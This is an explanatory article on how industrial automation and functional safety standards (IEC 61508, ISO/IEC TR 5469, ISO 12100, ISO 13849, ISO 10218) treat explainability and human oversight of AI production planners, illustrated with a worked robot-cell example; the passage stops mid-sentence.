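# Explainability and human oversight requirements in industrial automation standards

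## Production planners and how standards set requirements

Industrial automation is the use of control equipment and software to run machines and processes with little manual work. International standards cover most parts of it, including the reliability of safety equipment, the design of machines and robots, the running of chemical plants, the security of control networks and, more recently, artificial intelligence in general. In a conventional plant, an engineer decides in advance which steps a product goes through, and a fixed program carries them out. An AI planner is software that selects and orders the steps itself to reach a goal. People who work alongside, build, buy or inspect a plant with an AI planner need to know what they can find out about the planner's choices and what control they keep over them. The standards address these questions in scattered places, and some of the texts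 that would settle them do not exist yet.

### The control layers of a conventional plant

The smallest unit of automation is the control loop. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it in its 2023 guide to the security of operational technology (programmable systems that act on the physical world). A sensor measures a property such as temperature or position. A controller calculates a correction from the measurement and a target value, called the set point. An actuator, such as a valve or motor, applies the correction. On a factory floor, the controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly runs a stored program. Operators monitor the process and can change set points on a screen called the human-machine interface.

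Supervisory software coordinates several controllers. In NIST's example from parts manufacturing, a cell's supervisor coordinates one machine controller, which processes the part, and one robot controller, which handles raw stock and finished products.

Engineers commonly divide manufacturing operations into levels using ISA-95, a standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the same model in *Enterprise-control system integration* (2013). Level 0 is the physical process, and level 1 is the sensors and actuators. Level 2 is the controllers, which react within fractions of a second. Level 3 is production management. The OPC Foundation's *ISA-95* summary places detailed scheduling, work dispatching, recipes and maintenance at this level, on time scales from seconds to days. Level 4 is business planning, on time scales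 from days to months.

The borders between levels are not entirely firm. ISA places SCADA, the software operators use to monitor and control a whole site, at level 3. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries, places it at level 2. A supplier's statement that a planner "runs at level 3" is therefore of little use unless the supplier also specifies which commands the planner can issue.

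A separate safety system operates alongside these layers. In process plants, it has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold that engineers set in advance. In machine shops, light curtains and interlocked doors serve a similar purpose. Each of these protections is a safety function, meaning it brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. According to NIST, designers often keep the safety system independent so that a fault in ordinary control cannot disable it, although some newer products let the safety and control systems communicate.

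### What changes when software picks the steps

*A Research Agenda for AI Planning* (Köcher, Heesch and colleagues, 2021) divides the work of a planner into modelling, planning and scheduling. The model describes the plant's machines, the process steps they can perform and the product. Planning finds the steps that turn the raw part into the finished one. Scheduling then assigns each step a machine and a start time. When the paper appeared, experts typically did all of this by hand, which took much effort and led to long downtimes. Some planners search over a written description of the available steps, and others use machine learning or language models.

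A planner makes decisions that a production engineer or shift supervisor used to make, mostly at level 3, and the PLCs below still carry them out. Speed alone makes this division sensible. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) describes a prototype assistant, built on language models, for a mine's control room. It took between 70 and 130 seconds to handle each of the four queries the paper reports in detail. That is fast enough for dispatching work but too slow for stopping a robot arm, and the mine's existing control systems keep all real-time control.

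An engineer can list every sequence that a fixed program will run, test each one and give the list to whoever assesses the risks. This may not be possible with a planner, which can generate a new sequence on the day it runs.

One production cell shows what this means in practice. It makes a metal housing that needs holes, a wash and an inspection. A drill makes the holes in 6 minutes, and a milling machine can make the same holes in 9. Washing takes 3 minutes and inspection 2. A robot moves the housing three times (to the machine that makes the holes, to the washer, to the inspection station), at 1 minute per transfer. The two possible routes take

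- by drill: 6 + 3 + 2 + 3 × 1 = 14 minutes;
- by milling machine: 9 + 3 + 2 + 3 × 1 = 17 minutes.

A planner aiming for the shortest time picks the drill. The milling machine has other jobs in the meantime, and a worker loads it by hand.

The drill then fails, and the planner replans. Replanning means producing a new plan during operation because the order, the equipment or the state of the plant has changed. The new plan sends the robot to the milling machine, which is the best remaining option by the planner's criterion, at three minutes per housing. But none of the figures 9, 3, 2 and 1 represents the worker, who may have both hands in the space the robot now reaches into.

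How dangerous this is depends on the risk assessment done before the cell went into service. A risk assessment covers certain steps, orders of steps and parameter values, which together make up the assessed range. If the assessors considered the robot at the milling machine with a worker present, the new route lies inside that range, and the cell should have a guard or sensor for this case. If they assumed that the robot serves only the drill, the cell may have no safety function for this hazard, and the worker could be hurt even if every safety device worked as designed.

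### Advice, approval and automatic replanning

How much the planner may do on its own is a setting, and the drill failure plays out differently under each choice.

A planner that only advises displays a message that the drill is down and that milling would take 17 minutes. The operator decides what to do, and a person enters the change. Under automatic planning with approval, the planner prepares the complete new plan, and the cell runs it once the operator accepts. Under automatic replanning without approval, the robot goes to the milling machine, and the operator learns of the change from the screen or the robot.

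The mining prototype has nearly the same three settings, which Guerin and colleagues call suggestion, approval and automatic. Its users can choose one for each type of situation. The automatic setting is only for actions that someone has authorised beforehand and that can be undone, while safety-critical actions go to a person. This rule is sensible, but it depends on someone sorting the actions correctly. For example, sending a robot to another machine looks reversible on a production schedule, but it may not be in practice. The prototype relies entirely on this sorting, because the independent check against safety rules is part of the design but does not yet run.

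The degree of human oversight in automatic replanning can vary. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) sets out a common vocabulary: a human "in the loop" approves an action, a human "on the loop" can veto it, and a human "off the loop" learns of it afterwards. If the cell displayed its new plan for thirty seconds with a cancel button, the operator would nominally be on the loop, but an operator at the far end of the hall who could not cancel in time would in effect be off it.

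An operator who has accepted forty sound plans may well accept the forty-first without reading it. This is called automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output more than is warranted. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists as an open question how to keep people who approve an agent's actions from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals.

CISA and its partner agencies mainly distinguish passive AI systems, whose recommendations can go through a plant's existing change procedure, from active systems, which directly influence control. They warn that problems with active systems can escalate before operators notice, and they advise plant owners to limit active AI control without a human in the loop.

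Two official definitions are a poor guide to how much oversight is lost when a production cell moves from human approval to automatic replanning. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that the IEC's vocabulary defines the degree of automation as the share of a system's functions that run automatically. Making replanning automatic changes only one function among perhaps hundreds, so the share barely rises, but it removes the last human check before the robot acts. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes the AI vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, which reserves "autonomy" for systems that can modify their own intended domain of use or their goal without outside intervention. The cell's planner changes the route but not the goal, so under that definition it is not autonomous even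 when nobody approves its plans.

### How standards bind

Most of the relevant standards come from the IEC and from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. Both follow the drafting rules in Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2021), which give certain verbs precise meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, from which anyone claiming conformance to the document cannot deviate. "Should" marks a recommendation, which favours one course of action but leaves others open. "May" gives permission. Committees use "must", which sounds strictest in ordinary English, only for constraints from outside the document, such as a national law or a law of nature.

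The same rules allow only requirements that someone can verify objectively. A committee may not write that a part shall be "sufficiently strong", because that is a matter of opinion. "Sufficiently explainable" would presumably fail for the same reason. To set a requirement for a planner's explanations, a committee has to specify something an assessor can check, such as a record with certain contents or a display that names the failed machine. It is harder to write a requirement that a tired operator understand the display, though a committee could specify a test with users.

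The type of document matters as much as the verb.

| Document | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | A text that rests on consensus and may contain requirements | ISO/IEC 12792, on the transparency of AI systems |
| Technical Specification (TS) | A text on a subject still in development, or one without enough support for a standard; may also contain requirements | ISO/IEC TS 6254, on explainability; ISO/IEC TS 8200, on controllability |
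| Technical Report (TR) | Information only, such as survey data or the state of the art; may contain no requirements, recommendations or permissions | ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI |

ISO (2025) published the transparency standard, a taxonomy of the information that different parties may need about an AI system, in November 2025. The explainability text from ISO/IEC (2025) appeared the same year, and ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) appeared a year earlier. It follows from the drafting rules that nobody can conform to a Technical Report in the way they can to a standard, so a supplier who advertises a planner as "compliant with TR 5469" is claiming a status that the report cannot give. Organisations that need a document quickly can also use a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO says must lapse or become a standard within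 six years.

None of these documents is binding by itself. The Directives say so and add that legislation or a contract can make a document binding by referring to it. If the buyer of the example cell writes a robot safety standard into the purchase contract, the supplier must meet every applicable "shall" in that standard, while a "should" remains advice unless the contract makes it a requirement. Under European Union law, compliance with certain standards creates a legal presumption that a machine meets the requirements they cover. Guidance from public authorities has less force than a contract or legislation, and CISA and its partners describe every action under their principles as voluntary.

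The cell's safety functions fall under mature standards whatever software picks the route, but the documents that might require a planner to explain its decisions are newer, less binding or not yet written. In *IEC TC 65*, a presentation of personal views, Belliardi (2026), secretary of the IEC committee for industrial measurement and control, says that AI in manufacturing must still meet current functional safety and cybersecurity standards. Belliardi also lists humans in or on the loop among the subjects that lack standards, along with support for logs, audits and the rationale of decisions. A series on industrial agents, IEC 63718, is in progress. CISA and its partners say that existing international AI standards broadly fit office IT and not plants.

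### Transparency, explainability and human oversight in the cell

Standards and guidance use three easily confused terms for what people should get from such a system. Transparency means that suitable information about the system is available to the people who need it. Explainability means that the factors behind a particular result can be expressed in a way people understand. CISA and its partners make a similar distinction, applying explainability to a single decision and transparency to the system as a whole. Human oversight is monitoring by people who can understand, correct, override or stop the system. It depends on controllability, the technical property that lets a person or another external agent intervene, but it also requires someone to be present and paying attention.

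Sources differ in how they separate transparency, explainability and oversight. Participants in an AI Standards Hub workshop drafted a definition of transparency for the responsible ISO/IEC committee. They wanted the information to be understandable as well as available, which brings transparency close to explanation. Köcher and colleagues count the transparency of a planner's decisions as part of explainability. Under explainability, they also ask that people be able to recognise and correct planning errors, which is closer to oversight.

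For the morning on which the drill failed, the three properties would give three people quite different things.

| | Operator | Engineer | Accident investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Notice, before the shift, that software picks the route and may send the robot to the milling machine | The planner's goal, the steps it can use, its limits and its software version | A record of which plan ran, when, on what machine data and with whose approval |
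| Explainability | "Drill unavailable; milling is the only other way to make the holes" | The reason the planner chose milling over waiting for a repair, and the discovery that its model leaves out the worker | The factors that produced this plan, and proof that the worker's presence was not among them |
| Human oversight | The means and the time to refuse the plan or stop the robot | The power to bar the milling route or to make it subject to approval | Evidence of who could have stepped in, what they saw and how long they had |

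A cell can have any one of these without the others. A stop button lets the operator halt the robot, but without notice that the robot is about to change its route, the operator has no reason to press it in time. Even a flawless explanation, if it arrives after the robot has moved, helps the engineer and the investigator but not the worker. Complete documentation of the planner may still not explain why it chose milling on a particular morning.

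An investigator depends on logging decisions that others made long before the accident. CISA and its partners advise plants to log AI decisions for later forensic analysis and to give the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from those of machines and users. Without a separate identity, the order that sent the robot to the milling machine might appear under the operator's login. The mining prototype attaches to each answer a trace of the software components that produced it. An investigator can use the trace to see which components ran, but it does not necessarily show why the system chose one option over another. The agencies call it an open question whether current explainability tools are adequate for industrial plants.

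Explanations don't help when a process moves too fast for a person to oversee it. NIST calls human oversight and control essential in most safety-critical operations, but also notes that people may be unable to meet the timing some processes require, so automatic controllers have to take over. In the cell, an operator can judge a new plan in a minute or so and refuse it, but only a safety function is fast enough to respond once the robot is moving towards the worker's hands.

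## Functional safety: IEC 61508 and its AI documents

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems that act in hazardous situations, such as one that stops a robot before it reaches a worker's hands. Its basic standard is IEC 61508. Manufacturers certify sensors and controllers to it, and committees have used it as the model for standards on process plants, machinery, cars and railways. Anyone who claims conformity must meet parts 1 to 4. Parts 5 to 7 contain guidance and examples.

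The standard grew out of an earlier dispute about opaque technology, which Lundteigen (2026) recounts in *Functional Safety*, a university text from Norway. Until the 1980s, safety logic ran on electromechanical relays, whose behaviour engineers could understand and check fairly easily. When PLCs arrived, many specialists objected that software was less transparent and harder to verify, that its faults could stay hidden for a long time, and that people could change it too easily. People now raise much the same objections to AI. The industry's answer, which the IEC first published in 1998, placed requirements on the people who specify, program, test and maintain controllers, rather than requiring controllers to explain their actions.

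### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

IEC 61508 divides the life of a safety system into 16 phases, from the first concept to decommissioning. In the first five, analysts work out what could go wrong and how much protection the plant needs. They start with the "equipment under control", which in the example cell means the robot, the drill, the milling machine, the washer and the inspection station. Their analysis also covers hazards from the ordinary control system, which includes the planner. They leave out the safety systems because they do not yet know which ones they will need.

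For each hazardous event, such as the robot arm striking a worker, the analysts estimate how often it would happen and how severe the harm could be. They then compare each risk with the level that the company, the authorities or society accepts. Many analysts use HAZOP, a workshop in which designers, operators and maintenance staff go through a process piece by piece and look for deviations. The method comes from chemical plants, but it also works for sequences of activities, so a team could apply it to the routes through the cell. Machinery has its own risk assessment standard, ISO 12100.

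If a risk is too high, the analysts call for measures to reduce it, which may include a safety function. In the cell, this might be a light curtain at the milling machine that stops the robot whenever the worker's arms are in its way. The function then receives a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades of how reliably it must work. The reliability targets take two forms, depending on how often the plant needs the function.

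| SIL | Needed less than once a year: average probability of failure when needed | Needed at least once a year, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A demand is an occasion on which a safety function has to act. For a function that rarely has to act, the rate of hazardous events is roughly the demand rate multiplied by the probability that the function fails on demand. With one demand a year and a failure probability of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 range, the rate is 0.005 hazardous events a year, or one in 200 years.

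These figures mainly describe random hardware failures. Software does not wear out, so its failures come from mistakes in specifying or writing it, and they recur whenever the same conditions return. Engineers cannot always put a probability on these systematic faults, so the SIL also determines how much care developers must take, including which methods they use and how strictly they apply them.

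A SIL always applies to a particular safety function, so the sales claim "SIL 2 robot cell" is close to meaningless. The example planner has no SIL unless someone makes it part of a safety function.

### How the standard makes software understandable

Part 3 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) applies to software that forms part of a safety-related system or that engineers use to develop one. Developers first specify what the software must do, then design its architecture and modules, write the code, and test it from single modules up to the complete system. At each stage they verify that the result matches what the previous stage specified. Finally, they validate the finished software against the safety requirements.

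Tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it does much to make the design understandable. Lundteigen traces the requirement "The software shall trip the reactor on high pressure" to a pressure transmitter on channel 5 of a particular input card and a shutdown valve on channel 2 of an output card. An assessor can start from any safety requirement and find where the controller implements it, or start from a piece of code and look for the requirement behind it.

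The code has to be simple enough to analyse. At every SIL, part 3 highly recommends a suitable programming language, used without features that are difficult to verify, such as recursion and pointers. Manufacturers turn such recommendations into rules for their customers. For example, ABB's safety manual for its AC 800M controller prohibits loops in safety programs written in the structured text language. A planner that searches through possible sequences depends on loops, so an engineer could hardly write one under this rule, however well it explained its plans.

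People who did not work on the design, often from an outside company, then carry out a functional safety assessment. They spot-check the main documents, from the hazard analysis to staff training, and question the project team. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, requires one such assessment before start-up and others at intervals during operation. One item on a sample checklist in Lundteigen is whether the program contains comments that explain complex functions and refer to the safety functions concerned.

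Part 3 also lists "simplicity and understandability" among the properties that safety software should have. The list is in Annex C, which is informative according to the contents page of BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/ programmable electronic safety-related systems Software requirements* (2010).

All of these measures help the people who build, check and modify the system, but they do not require a running system to output reasons for a particular action. Such output would add nothing for a light curtain, which stops the robot for a single reason already stated in the requirements.

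### AI in the 2010 edition and the coming revision

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and, according to Lundteigen, does not permit AI. Lundteigen traces the difficulty to the list of software properties in Annex C. An AI system's specification is implicit in its training data, so it is vaguer than a written one. Reviewers cannot check a trained model the way they check code. The model is not very transparent and may behave unexpectedly if its training data were incomplete. These are good objections to machine learning in a safety function, but they apply much less to a planner that searches over a description its engineers wrote.

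The standard's tables grade techniques for each SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". The lowest grade is not a formal ban, but developers who use a technique with that grade should justify their choice. The table on software architecture has two entries that sound relevant to a planner, "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and "dynamic reconfiguration". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unaltered adoption of the Technical Report ISO/IEC TR 5469, comments on this table entry by entry. It does not repeat the grades, so developers have to look them up in part 3 of the standard, but it notes that both entries are under review for future editions.

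Both entries concern the architecture of safety software. Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers only software in a safety system or software for developing one, so the table's grade for "dynamic reconfiguration" does not apply to replanning, even though the example planner reconfigures the cell in the everyday sense when it sends housings to the milling machine. The example in TR 5469 is a model whose weights change as an individual robot learns.

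In May 2026, Belliardi listed third editions of all seven parts of IEC 61508 as work in progress, along with two new documents, one on semiconductors and one on hardware or software built to the car industry's standard. The list gives no publication dates. Lundteigen's July 2026 text still treats the 2010 edition as current.

### Usage levels and technology classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, in January 2024. As a Technical Report, it contains no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for developing safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The example cell, with its planner and light curtain, belongs to the third category.

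The document sorts uses of AI by their relation to the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system; automated decisions possible | A trained model that decides when the robot must stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system; no automated decisions | Diagnosis of faults in the safety system |
| B1 | Used only in development; the resulting function can make automated decisions | A tool that generates the stopping logic |
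| B2 | Used only in development; the resulting function makes no automated decisions | A tool that helps to develop a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect influence on it | Software that raises or lowers the demand rate |
| D | Outside the safety function and without influence on it, thanks to separation and control of the AI's behaviour | Software in a sealed-off computing environment |

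A separate scale classifies the technology by how far engineers can assure its safety. They can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but additional methods can cover the rest. For Class III, no known methods reduced the risk sufficiently when the document was published.

At levels A1 to C, Class I technology can follow existing standards, Class II needs additional requirements, and Class III has no recognised route to acceptance. At level D, existing concepts of risk reduction are enough for every class. A planner built on a model that nobody can verify could therefore pass at level D but would have no recognised route at level C. Level D is also the only level at which the classification table allows the AI to keep learning during operation.

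One system can contain components of several classes. In a neural network, the software libraries may belong to Class I while the trained model belongs to Class II or III. Engineers can often apply the existing standards to models whose parameters they write by hand, at least when the models are simple. An explicit-model planner, which searches over a written description of the available steps, their conditions and their effects, is therefore a candidate for Class I. To qualify, its developers have to carry out the reviews and tests that the standards prescribe, in addition to making the model readable.

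### Automation and explainability as risk factors

TR 5469 treats a high level of automation as a risk factor because people may struggle to notice and control unexpected behaviour. Its scale runs from no automation, through assistance and partial, conditional, high and full automation, to autonomy. The IEC's vocabulary barely distinguishes approved plans from automatic replanning, but on this scale the change from one to the other would probably be a move from partial to high automation.

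One remedy is a supervisor that validates or approves the AI's decisions. The supervisor can be a technical function or a person, and a simulation can help a person by showing the outcome of each possible decision. The document also warns that human oversight sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can introduce new risks. Its example is a driver who is unaware of black ice, does not understand why the autonomous car is driving so carefully, and takes over.

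Something similar could happen in the cell. Suppose the planner avoids the drill because a bearing is overheating, but the screen shows only the longer route. An operator under pressure to finish the order might force the drill back into service. In both cases the person has control but doesn't know why the system is behaving as it is, which makes the control dangerous. This is the best argument in TR 5469 for explaining individual decisions to the people who can override them.

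The document otherwise describes both benefits and drawbacks of explainability. A high level of explainability protects against unpredictable behaviour but sometimes leads to worse decisions. Too much transparency can overload people with information or conflict with security and trade secrets. A system's explanation of its decision can be clear and coherent but inaccurate or incomplete. Even decision trees, which are considered readable, quickly become too complex to understand in real applications. An evaluation of a system's explanations should therefore consider whether they are correct, complete and reproducible, and whether the intended recipient, who may be a developer, a first responder or a bystander, understands them.

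In the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, most of the practical benefits of explainability go to developers and assessors. If people could completely explain a trained model's behaviour, they could in theory treat the model as Class I. They can also extract some of what a model has learned and program it conventionally. Partial explanations are less useful. Understanding the middle layers of a neural network does not show that the network is safe, because processes in the other layers may invalidate the explanation.

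According to the document, enforcing sufficient explanations for every Class II system is impractical for now. It describes a more modest measure, which is to evaluate and document how interpretable a model is. This evaluation can help developers choose between models and help investigators analyse a failure. Explanations can also help after an accident if the plant has recorded the input data and can reproduce it.

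IEC 61508 recognises an order of priority for reducing risk: first inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. TR 5469 deals with guards and protective devices and offers no method for AI in the other two roles. A supplier who counted the planner's on-screen explanations as a safety measure would presumably be relying on information for users, so TR 5469 would not support the claim.

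### Conventional guards around an AI-controlled machine

In one architecture in TR 5469, a monitor checks the AI component and switches to a simpler back-up when it detects an unsafe condition. The back-up may be a conventional controller, or it may just cut the power. The monitor can look for inputs unlike those in the training data or compare the outputs with a known boundary.

The monitor must react while the system can still reach a safe state. A robot arm that moves at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 metres to stop. If the monitor reacts only when the arm enters the worker's space, the arm will travel at least 0.25 metres into that space, plus the distance it covers during the monitor's reaction time.

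Engineers can also restrict the commands. A conventional function calculates the permitted range and blocks or limits any command outside it, an arrangement sometimes called a safety cage. In the cell, the controller could block any transfer to the milling machine unless the light curtain is working and the space in front of the machine is clear. The function needs the command and the state of the machine, but not the reason behind the plan.

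If such limits are too simple, the AI component ends up imitating the limiter, and the plant loses the benefit of using AI. For example, a cage that barred the robot from the milling machine altogether would keep the worker safe, but a broken drill would then stop production, as it would in a cell without a planner.

Developers can also use redundancy, in which a voting function combines the results of several AI components. This works only if the components do not make the same mistakes, so developers may use different teams, training data and hardware. Two copies of the example planner would agree on the milling machine every time, because the worker is missing from both models.

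### The ISO/IEC 22440 series

The successor to TR 5469 is a three-part series, ISO/IEC 22440. Part 1 is to contain requirements for processes, methods and architectures, according to the project entry in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. They cover the same three uses of AI as TR 5469, and users are to apply them together with existing functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes it as applicable to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, with more detail on machine learning and some general points on how security threats can affect safety. Part 3 gives examples of application.

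Belliardi listed all three parts of ISO/IEC 22440 as in progress in May 2026, so a supplier could then promise compliance only with a draft. Part 3, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, had reached the furthest stage on record. The voting and comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. National standards bodies comment on a committee draft, and it can still change. All three parts are planned as Technical Specifications.

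An AI committee and a functional safety committee share the work. In *AI robots in industrial automation* (Naden, 2026), Riccardo Mariani, the convenor of their joint working group, argues for combining safety functions in the robot with safety functions in the surrounding factory, which can supply context. In the example cell, a sensor at the milling machine could detect the worker before they came within range of the robot's own sensors.

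BSI describes the intended readers as professionals who develop safety-related systems with AI in their safety functions. Plant owners whose planner stays outside those functions will probably find less in the series that applies to them, although it also covers conventional protection around AI systems.

### The example planner at level D and at level C

The planner qualifies for level D if it has no influence on any safety function. It must be separated from those functions, with no means of changing the safety controller's program or switching off the light curtain. Level D also requires control of the AI's behaviour. The cell could achieve this with a fixed filter that passes only transfers between the drill, the washer and the inspection station, all behind a fence. The cell must also be designed so that no choice among these transfers creates additional demands on the safety functions.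 The planner could then use any class of AI technology.

Suppose the plant allows the route to the milling machine and relies on the light curtain there. The planner still has no access to the safety system, but its choices affect how often the light curtain has to act. ISO/IEC give such a change in demand rate as their example of level C.

In an example with invented figures, the assessors expect that once every two years the robot will approach the milling machine while the worker is in the way. The light curtain fails dangerously once in 100 years on average, and technicians test it every year. A failure stays undiscovered for about half a year, so the light curtain is out of action for 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of the time. This is in the SIL 2 range for functions that the plant rarely needs. The expected rate of hazardous events is 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 a year, or one in 400 years.

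After a change to its goal, the planner uses the milling machine whenever the drill is busy, and the robot and the worker now get in each other's way 20 times a year. The light curtain is unchanged, but a demand will now follow almost every failure before the annual test reveals it. Hazardous events therefore happen about as often as the light curtain fails, once in 100 years, which is four times the rate the assessors accepted. With more than one demand a year, the hourly targets also apply. The light curtain's failure rate of 0.01 a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour (0.01 / 8,760), which is only SIL 1.

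Plant staff can detect such a change without an explanation from the planner. Lundteigen describes information systems that record when a safety function acts, so an engineer can compare how often it acts with what the assessors assumed. Explanations become useful afterwards, when the engineer wants to know which goal or rule led the planner to send the robot to the milling machine so often.

The obvious repair can push the planner into a stricter level. An engineer who notices that the worker is missing from the planner's model may add a rule against transfers to the milling machine while someone is loading it. As an extra precaution, this is sensible and leaves the planner at level C, which includes AI that provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical. But if the plant then removes the light curtain, or accepts a less reliable one because of the new rule, the planner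 has taken over part of a safety function. It now belongs at level A1, and the software requirements of IEC 61508 apply to it. (Whether it is then a "safety component" in the legal sense is a separate question.)

### Does separation make explainability unnecessary?

One reading of these documents is that a planner never needs to be explainable for safety reasons as long as the safety system is independent. Good arguments support this reading. A light curtain stops the robot in the same way whether a planner, an operator or a software fault sent it to the milling machine. Engineers can focus verification on a small, simple system and leave the planner free to change. Where reliable tests for the AI are hard to construct, TR 5469 describes the option of redesigning the system so that the AI no longer influences a risk.

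The argument assumes, however, that every hazard the planner can create has a safety function. If the cell's assessors left out the milling route, the independence of the other safety functions does not protect the worker. Rising demand rates cause a similar problem, because the safety function exists but the assumptions behind its SIL no longer hold. The hazard analysis in IEC 61508 includes hazards that arise from the ordinary control system, so the analysts need to know what the planner can command.

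The analysts need this transparency about the planner's range before the cell starts up, but they do not need the reason for each plan. In the example, the robot moves between five places: the raw stock, the drill, the milling machine, the washer and the inspection station. Counting each direction separately, there are 5 × 4 = 20 possible transfers. If the analysts have judged all 20 safe, and no transfer becomes more dangerous because of earlier ones, they have covered every sequence the planner can generate. If the order matters, for instance because a part is still hot, they have to assess combinations as well. They also need a limit on how often the planner may use the transfers that place demands on a safety function.

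Separation therefore removes the safety reason for explaining individual plans only if the planner stays within an assessed range and its effect on demand rates is bounded. Even then, the black ice example applies to operators who can override the planner. If the plant counts an operator's response as a layer of protection, the operator's understanding is part of that protection.

Regulators have said little in public about this argument. Some of the closest guidance is the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), whose contributors include former inspectors from the UK's Health and Safety Executive and its Office for Nuclear Regulation. According to the guidance, UK enforcing authorities require owners and suppliers, where necessary, to demonstrate that a system is safe. Owners and suppliers normally do this by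 following standards and recognised codes of practice, and can argue from first principles where there are none. The guidance recommends precaution where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe. Because the usual methods for building AI differ greatly from those in conventional safety standards, it expects developers to address the differences with alternative safety arguments.

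For a planner outside the safety system, an obvious argument of this kind would be that the planner is separate from that system, and the owner would have to show that this is true in the actual cell. The Institution of Engineering and Technology also warns that AI makes a system more complex, which can harm its integrity, especially when people modify it. It advises version control for the data, the AI algorithms and third-party code throughout the system's life. In the cell, a routine update that adds a sixth place to the planner's model would increase the possible transfers from 20 to 30, and the assessors would not have judged any of the ten new ones.

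## Machine and robot safety: ISO 12100, ISO 13849 and ISO 10218

The safety of the example cell depends on a risk assessment that people carry out before the cell goes into service. ISO 12100 sets out the assessment procedure for all machines. ISO 13849-1 grades the control functions required by the assessment, and ISO 10218 adds requirements for industrial robots. Standards for one kind of machine, such as ISO 10218, take precedence over general standards where their provisions differ.

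### The ISO 12100 procedure

The current edition of ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), is for designers, who start by defining the machine's limits. Use limits cover what the machine is for and who works with it, space limits cover how far it moves and how much room people need, and time limits cover how long its parts last. Other limits may cover the workpiece. For the example cell, a designer might write that the robot carries housings between the drill, the washer and the inspection station, and that a worker loads the milling machine by hand for other jobs. The rest of the assessment relies on this description, so if it is wrong or too narrow, even careful assessors will overlook hazards.

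The designers then go through the tasks people perform at the machine, including setting up, cleaning and clearing faults, and identify what could hurt someone during each. For each hazard, they estimate how severe the harm could be and how probable it is. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how likely the hazardous event is and whether a person could avoid the harm. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable and, if not, reduce it with measures applied in a fixed order.

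The first step is to change the design, for example by moving the milling machine's loading position out of the robot's reach. Safeguards, such as a light curtain or an interlocked door, come second. Information for use comes last and covers the remaining risk through warning signs, signals and the manual. The designers repeat the assessment after each measure because it can create a new hazard, such as a door that traps fingers. A message that the robot is about to visit the milling machine is only information for use, as are the planner's on-screen explanations.

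ISO 12100 also gives guidance on documenting the assessment. For a planner, this record may be the most valuable source of transparency in the machinery standards, because an engineer can look up the assessed range in it.

The standard is being revised, and the public enquiry on the latest draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), closed on 14 September 2026. DIN lists hygiene, cybersecurity and protection against corruption among the new subjects. The testing company Intertek (2025) counts AI and machine learning among the most disputed subjects, and the committee was still debating whether the standard should use those terms. Another dispute is over how to keep remote control and software updates from creating new hazards, which matters at least as much to a planner.

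### Performance levels in ISO 13849-1

A light curtain can stop a robot only if its sensor, logic and outputs work when someone reaches in. ISO 13849-1 expresses the required reliability as a performance level (PL) from a (lowest) to e (highest). Designers derive the required level from how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. They then show that their design reaches that level. The level a design reaches depends on its architecture, the average time to a dangerous failure and the share of dangerous faults that its own diagnostics detect.

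Performance levels correspond roughly to SILs and, like SILs, apply to a safety function rather than to the planner. However, the light curtain may need a higher performance level if the planner sends the robot to the milling machine so often that the worker is exposed more than the designers assumed.

### Human control in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218

ISO published both parts of the new edition in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as an incomplete machine. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers robot applications and cells, meaning the complete machine with its workpieces, supporting equipment and task program. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) made both parts harmonised standards, so complying with them now carries the legal presumption described earlier. That listing ends on 20 January 2027, when a new machinery law replaces the current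 directive.

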